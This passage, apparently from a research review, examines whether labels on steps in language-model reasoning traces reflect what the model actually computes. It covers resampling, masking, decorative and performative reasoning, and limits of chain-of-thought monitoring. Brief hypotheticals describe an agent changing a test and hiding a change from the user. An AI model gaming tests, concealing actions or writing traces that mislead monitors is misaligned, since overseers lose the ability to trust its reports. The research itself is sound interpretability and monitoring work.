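A language model has no clear counterpart to this small store. Its trace serves as working memory, but the trace can hold thousands of words at once, and the model also does calculations in its layers that never appear in the trace. Transformers have a mechanism called "attention", which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a calculation, but it operates many times in every layer and doesn't pick out a few thoughts that the model could report. So there is no general reason to expect a model to write down whatever its next step relies on.

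The argument about delay doesn't fully apply to models either. A person has to remember what they were thinking, while a model that is asked to explain its answer can usually reread its trace. Any information the model gets from the words is also available to an outside reader, so its position is much the same as that of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The model may also be able to use internal results from its earlier steps, but a fluent explanation isn't evidence that it did.

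Even a specific subgoal is weaker evidence from a model than from a person, because a model trained on many worked solutions could name a suitable subgoal without having used it. To see how much a stated reason adds, researchers can borrow the observer comparison and ask a second model to guess the first model's reasons from only the question and the answer. If the guesses match the stated reasons, those reasons may still be the real ones, but the first model's explanation is little evidence that they are.

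## Whether a coded step does what its label says

Researchers can delete a step from a model's reasoning trace, alter it, or have the model write a different one, then see whether the answer changes. A psychologist who codes a person's remark as a check can't do the same, because they can't remove it from the person's thinking.

In the invented trace for 24 × 36, the sentence "24 times 6 is 144, not 124" has the code "verify". If the model answers 844 when this sentence is removed, the check corrected a mistake. If the model still answers 864, the check may have been unnecessary, or the model may have found the mistake some other way.

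### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 20 traces from a small DeepSeek model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (which includes backtracking), result consolidation, self checking and final answer emission.

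One method forces the model to answer 100 times immediately after a sentence and compares those answers with ones forced just before it. Sentences coded as active computation had the largest effect on the answers. But a calculation may only carry out an earlier plan that had already largely determined the result.

Their main method, resampling, lets the model continue to the end 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They keep only the second set's continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of the original sentence is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose 80% of answers are correct with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the others give the same wrong answer. Then

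importance = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0.

By this measure, planning and uncertainty management influenced the model most. Active computation made up 33% of the sentences and planning only 16%, so counting the codes would have been a poor way to judge their influence.

In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first of those bits is a zero. It then wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666 in decimal". This sentence sharply raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after the sentence doesn't reveal this effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

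Self-checking had relatively little effect on the answer. In another trace, a check influenced the later text without helping. The model was counting the fours and eights in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and later wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That remark made several later checks 25–32 percentage points more likely. But one of the places it rechecked was the hundreds, where its count was already right, and its final answer was wrong.

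The low score for self-checking also depends on how the sentences were labelled. GPT-4o labelled the arithmetic in at least one check "active computation", so the self-checking category may mostly contain sentences that announce or confirm a check. The low score therefore doesn't show that the checking itself had little effect.

### Hiding a step from later ones

Bogdan and colleagues also hid individual sentences from the model's attention mechanism while the model reprocessed a finished trace, and measured how much its predictions for each later sentence changed. This is meant to isolate direct influence, whereas resampling also includes indirect effects. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Still, the two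 methods could easily give a researcher different answers about whether one particular sentence influenced another.

Lee and colleagues compared masking scores with the links in ReasoningFlow, which record what each step appears to depend on. For QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. The scores may therefore mostly reflect the distance between steps.

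The links aren't a perfect standard either, since most came from an error-prone model coder. Even a correct link only describes how a reader would connect parts of the text. A model might recompute an earlier result instead of looking back at it, and then masking would have little effect even though the link is logically right.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter a step instead of regenerating it. They add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers in a sentence, or delete the sentence if it has none. They then make the model answer immediately and measure its confidence in the answer it had given after the full trace.

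They do this twice, with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too. The intact version tests whether the step is necessary when the rest of the working is available. The altered version tests whether the step is enough to lead the model to its answer when the other working is unreliable. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

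The figures below are invented confidences in the answer 864 for two sentences from the multiplication trace.

| Sentence | Earlier steps intact: original, altered | Earlier steps altered: original, altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24 times 6 is 144, not 124." | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.10 | ½ (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20 |
| "Double-checking: 864, yes, that's right." | 0.99, 0.79 | 0.70, 0.10 | ½ (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.40 |

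The second sentence contains no checking, but it could still score higher because the model can copy 864 from it. A high score means the model used something in the sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence did what its label says.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". In the 2026 revision of the paper, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on a standard mathematics test scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some appeared to be self-checks. In one trace, the model had already found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", recalculated the length to seven decimal places, and rounded it to 4.14 again. Each step of this check scored below 0.005.

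Another example is less convincing. The model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then checked the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth, even when the earlier steps were altered too. But Zhao and colleagues alter only the numbers in earlier steps, and "cot x" contains none. The answer would have remained in the text, so the test could hardly have shown whether the check could lead the model to it.

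Pruning provides better evidence that low-scoring steps are unnecessary. On the mathematics test, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average trace length fell by one third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper incorrectly reports this as a 66% reduction.

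The researchers also studied cases where altered earlier steps had led a model to a wrong answer even though its trace contained a correct check. They shifted the model's activations (its internal numerical states) on the check in the direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At best, this made the model use the check and recover the correct answer in about 51% of cases. Two checks with the same wording and the same code can therefore differ in whether the model uses them.

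### Writing on after settling on an answer

A check may also have no effect on the answer because the model has already settled on one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated when nine models settled on an answer in seven sets of reasoning problems. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output calculation to activations from earlier layers to estimate which word the model is likely to produce. The study counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace yet.

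The two matched on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types.

| Type | What it means | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| confabulated step | the estimated probability hardly changes during a mismatch | 58.0% |
| hidden reasoning | the probability jumps but the stated answer doesn't change | 19.9% |
| contradictory state | the estimate strongly disagrees with the text | 15.5% |
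| silent error correction | a run of mismatches ends without a stated correction | 5.2% |
| premature convergence | the model commits at least two steps before the text gives the answer | 1.4% |

In one confabulated example, a DeepSeek model assigned the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step but wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path". A coder would reasonably label that sentence "verify".

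The 58% figure is hard to interpret, though. The definition of a confabulated step requires only a mismatch and a nearly constant probability, so it would also fit a trace that has already stated the answer while the estimated probability stays low. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence, so it is doubtful that most of them followed an early commitment. The estimate is also for the correct answer rather than the model's own, so it can miss a commitment to a wrong answer.

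The interventions are more persuasive. Replacing the text of steps that fitted only the confabulated type lowered accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps did. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random one, though some of this difference could come from where the cuts fell, since a later cut leaves more working in place.

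Three people sorted 100 mismatches into the five types with an AC1 of 0.71. They saw a summary of the probabilities as well as the trace, so this doesn't show that people could recognize the types from the text alone. Three model judges reached an AC1 of 0.78 but a kappa of only 0.36, because they labeled 82% of cases premature convergence. Their majority label matched the automatic one in 24% of cases.

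Li, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that text-based coders miss performative reasoning. But the judges gave each case a single label, while the automatic method counted steps. The paper is also inconsistent about what the judges saw. According to the main text, they saw only the trace, but according to the appendix, they also received summary signals.

They also report that written reasoning improves accuracy most where its timing matches the estimate least, which would be worrying for monitoring. But this result depends on a single set of planning problems. Removing that set changes the correlation from −0.42 to +0.09.

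### Correct answers from invalid steps

Coders may assume that the steps before a correct answer are at least a valid way to reach it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, using only valid traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

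| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that pass format and arithmetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

(The last column covers only the invalid traces that came with correct answers.)

A step can be invalid even when its arithmetic and result are correct. Suppose a marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs in each manatee, the model should add the number of salivary glands to the number of other organs. If it adds the number of manatees instead of glands, the total is the same because both numbers are 21, but the step uses the wrong quantity. A coder would have to compare the step with the problem to notice the error.

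Invalid text can still help a model. The researchers trained another model on traces in which the words of the first 30% of sentences were in random order. It solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces, although none of its traces passed the checker. Coders could say little about the scrambled part under any scheme.

Models trained on traces from unrelated problems correctly answered 82% of problems of up to 15 operations, compared with 88% for the model without traces. The 82% is therefore not evidence that the traces helped.

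The researchers also tested the label "selective planning", which many people would find natural. The standard models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need, but the training problems always asked for the last quantity in a chain. When they kept the same text but asked for a different quantity, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in 20-operation problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant information. The extra steps mostly led towards the quantity in the original question, so the models had learned to follow the chain as well as to leave out what they didn't need.

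The models are tiny and were trained on artificial problems, and the paper doesn't claim to measure faithfulness. An invalid trace may accompany valid internal reasoning. But the results show that the link between correct answers and valid steps can weaken on harder problems, even when nothing in training encourages a model to hide anything.

### What activations add to a label

Even so, *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of step leave different patterns in a model's activations, which suggests that labels are not arbitrary. GPT-5 labelled pieces of correct traces with eight operations, including recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, deduction and arithmetic. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations and tested it on other pieces.

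The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example of an operation than to an example of something else. Guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was 0.937 using activations, 0.849 using only the words and 0.718 using only the step's position in the trace. The activations therefore contained information about the type of step beyond the individual words and the step's position.

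The labels were only moderately reliable. Three people labelled each of 84 pieces, agreeing with a kappa of 0.67, and GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of them. The comparison with text used classifiers that mostly counted words, and a better text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

The classifier scored almost as well on steps with factual errors (0.955) as on similar steps without them (0.971). The activations can therefore indicate that a model is doing arithmetic, or trying to, without showing that the arithmetic is right. Jeong and colleagues say their labels approximately describe what the text does, not the model's hidden mental states.

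A model also has to represent what a text is doing in order to continue it sensibly. In their study of security flaws, Li, Ma and colleagues tested whether this could explain such results. Activations from DeepSeek-14B could be used to predict whether its trace identified a flaw, followed the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, with scores between 0.84 and 0.98. But classifiers that used only the text did about equally well. The activations had no greater advantage over the text on DeepSeek-14B's own traces than on another model's, which suggests that they may largely reflect what the model has read.

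### A trace can be useful without being faithful

Li, Ma and colleagues separate four properties that people often combine when they talk about transparent reasoning.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| visibility | Can anyone read the reasoning? | access to the trace |
| mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the output? | activations and, where possible, interventions |
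| mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model responsible for the behaviour? | interventions on that part |
| behavioural monitorability | Can a monitor detect the behaviour? | accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |

A monitor can work even if the trace isn't faithful. Suppose an agent writes "I'll change the test" whenever it is about to do so, but the sentence plays no part in its decision. An intervention that deleted the sentence would show it to be decorative, but a monitor could still rely on it as a warning. Conversely, a trace could describe the computation accurately in terms that no monitor can interpret.

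The security study provides some causal evidence that the model used the content of its trace. When the researchers removed the part of its activations associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts (p = 0.051). Yet the study's jury of models graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, when calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury had the reference answers, so its failure is poor evidence that the traces were unfaithful.

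Their second study used hints from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed in a small set of cases, but seven kinds of internal analysis found no compact mechanism behind the change. This supports the distinction less than it seems to, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the study doesn't show that the trace helped the monitor. The failure to find a compact mechanism also doesn't show that the trace was unfaithful, since the computation could be spread across the model.

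### How far to trust the interventions

The causal methods also have validity problems. Suppose a model makes a mistake and then writes two separate checks, either of which would correct it.

| Steps removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| none | 864 |
| first check | 864 |
| second check | 864 |
| both checks | 844 |

If either of two checks is enough to produce the same answer, testing one step at a time would make both seem to have no effect. Resampling has a similar problem, because a model will often write another check later when one is removed. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully account for steps with several sufficient causes. Researchers can remove related steps together, as Zhao and colleagues did when they pruned traces, but they can't test every combination in a trace with 144 sentences.

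Altered text may also be unlike anything the model would write. If "144" becomes "146" in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation, the model may recalculate the product. The step would then look unimportant because the model corrected the error. Interventions on activations can go wrong more visibly. When Li, Yang and colleagues removed the part of the activations associated with the answer, one model began to explain the problem normally but ended up repeating "umpus", a fragment of the answer. A wrong answer after that kind of collapse is weak evidence of what the original step did.

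Resampling avoids strange text because the model writes the replacement. But if nearly all the replacements mean the same thing as the original, few usable ones remain and the estimate becomes unreliable. This problem affects calculation steps more than planning steps.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different kinds of importance. In the Thought Anchors study, self-checking sentences received a lot of attention from certain parts of the model but had little effect on the answer. Calculations mattered most when the model had to answer immediately, while plans mattered most when it could continue. Researchers should therefore name the intervention and the outcome whenever they report a step's importance.

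When traces are coded for monitoring, researchers may need to measure a step's effect on something other than the final answer. For example, a sentence about hiding a change from the user could greatly affect what the agent tells the user without affecting whether the program works. To measure that effect, researchers would have to regenerate the sentence and compare the agent's later messages.

### What each kind of evidence supports

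Li, Ma and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they are claiming, what text or internal data they examined, and which parts of their argument they tested and which they assumed. For a sentence coded "verify", such a statement could look as follows.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| reliable coding of the text | the model wrote something that readers recognize as a check | whether the check is correct or affected anything |
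| the same code, plus a comparison with the problem | the check is valid | whether the model used it |
| the same code, plus activations that predict it better than the text does | the model represents this kind of step differently from others | whether that difference affects the answer |
| the same code, plus an intervention on the sentence | the sentence affected a particular outcome in the traces tested | whether it did so by checking, and whether other traces are similar |
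| the same code, plus a test against known behaviour in new cases | the code helps to detect that behaviour | whether the trace reflects the computation |

Intervening on a sentence supports the label "verify" only if the experiment includes a suitable comparison. Researchers could give the model two traces with the same checking sentence, one containing a mistake and one not. The sentence is behaving like a check if it leads the model to correct the mistake in the first trace and keep the right answer in the second. If the model instead moves towards whatever number the sentence contains, it is only copying that number.
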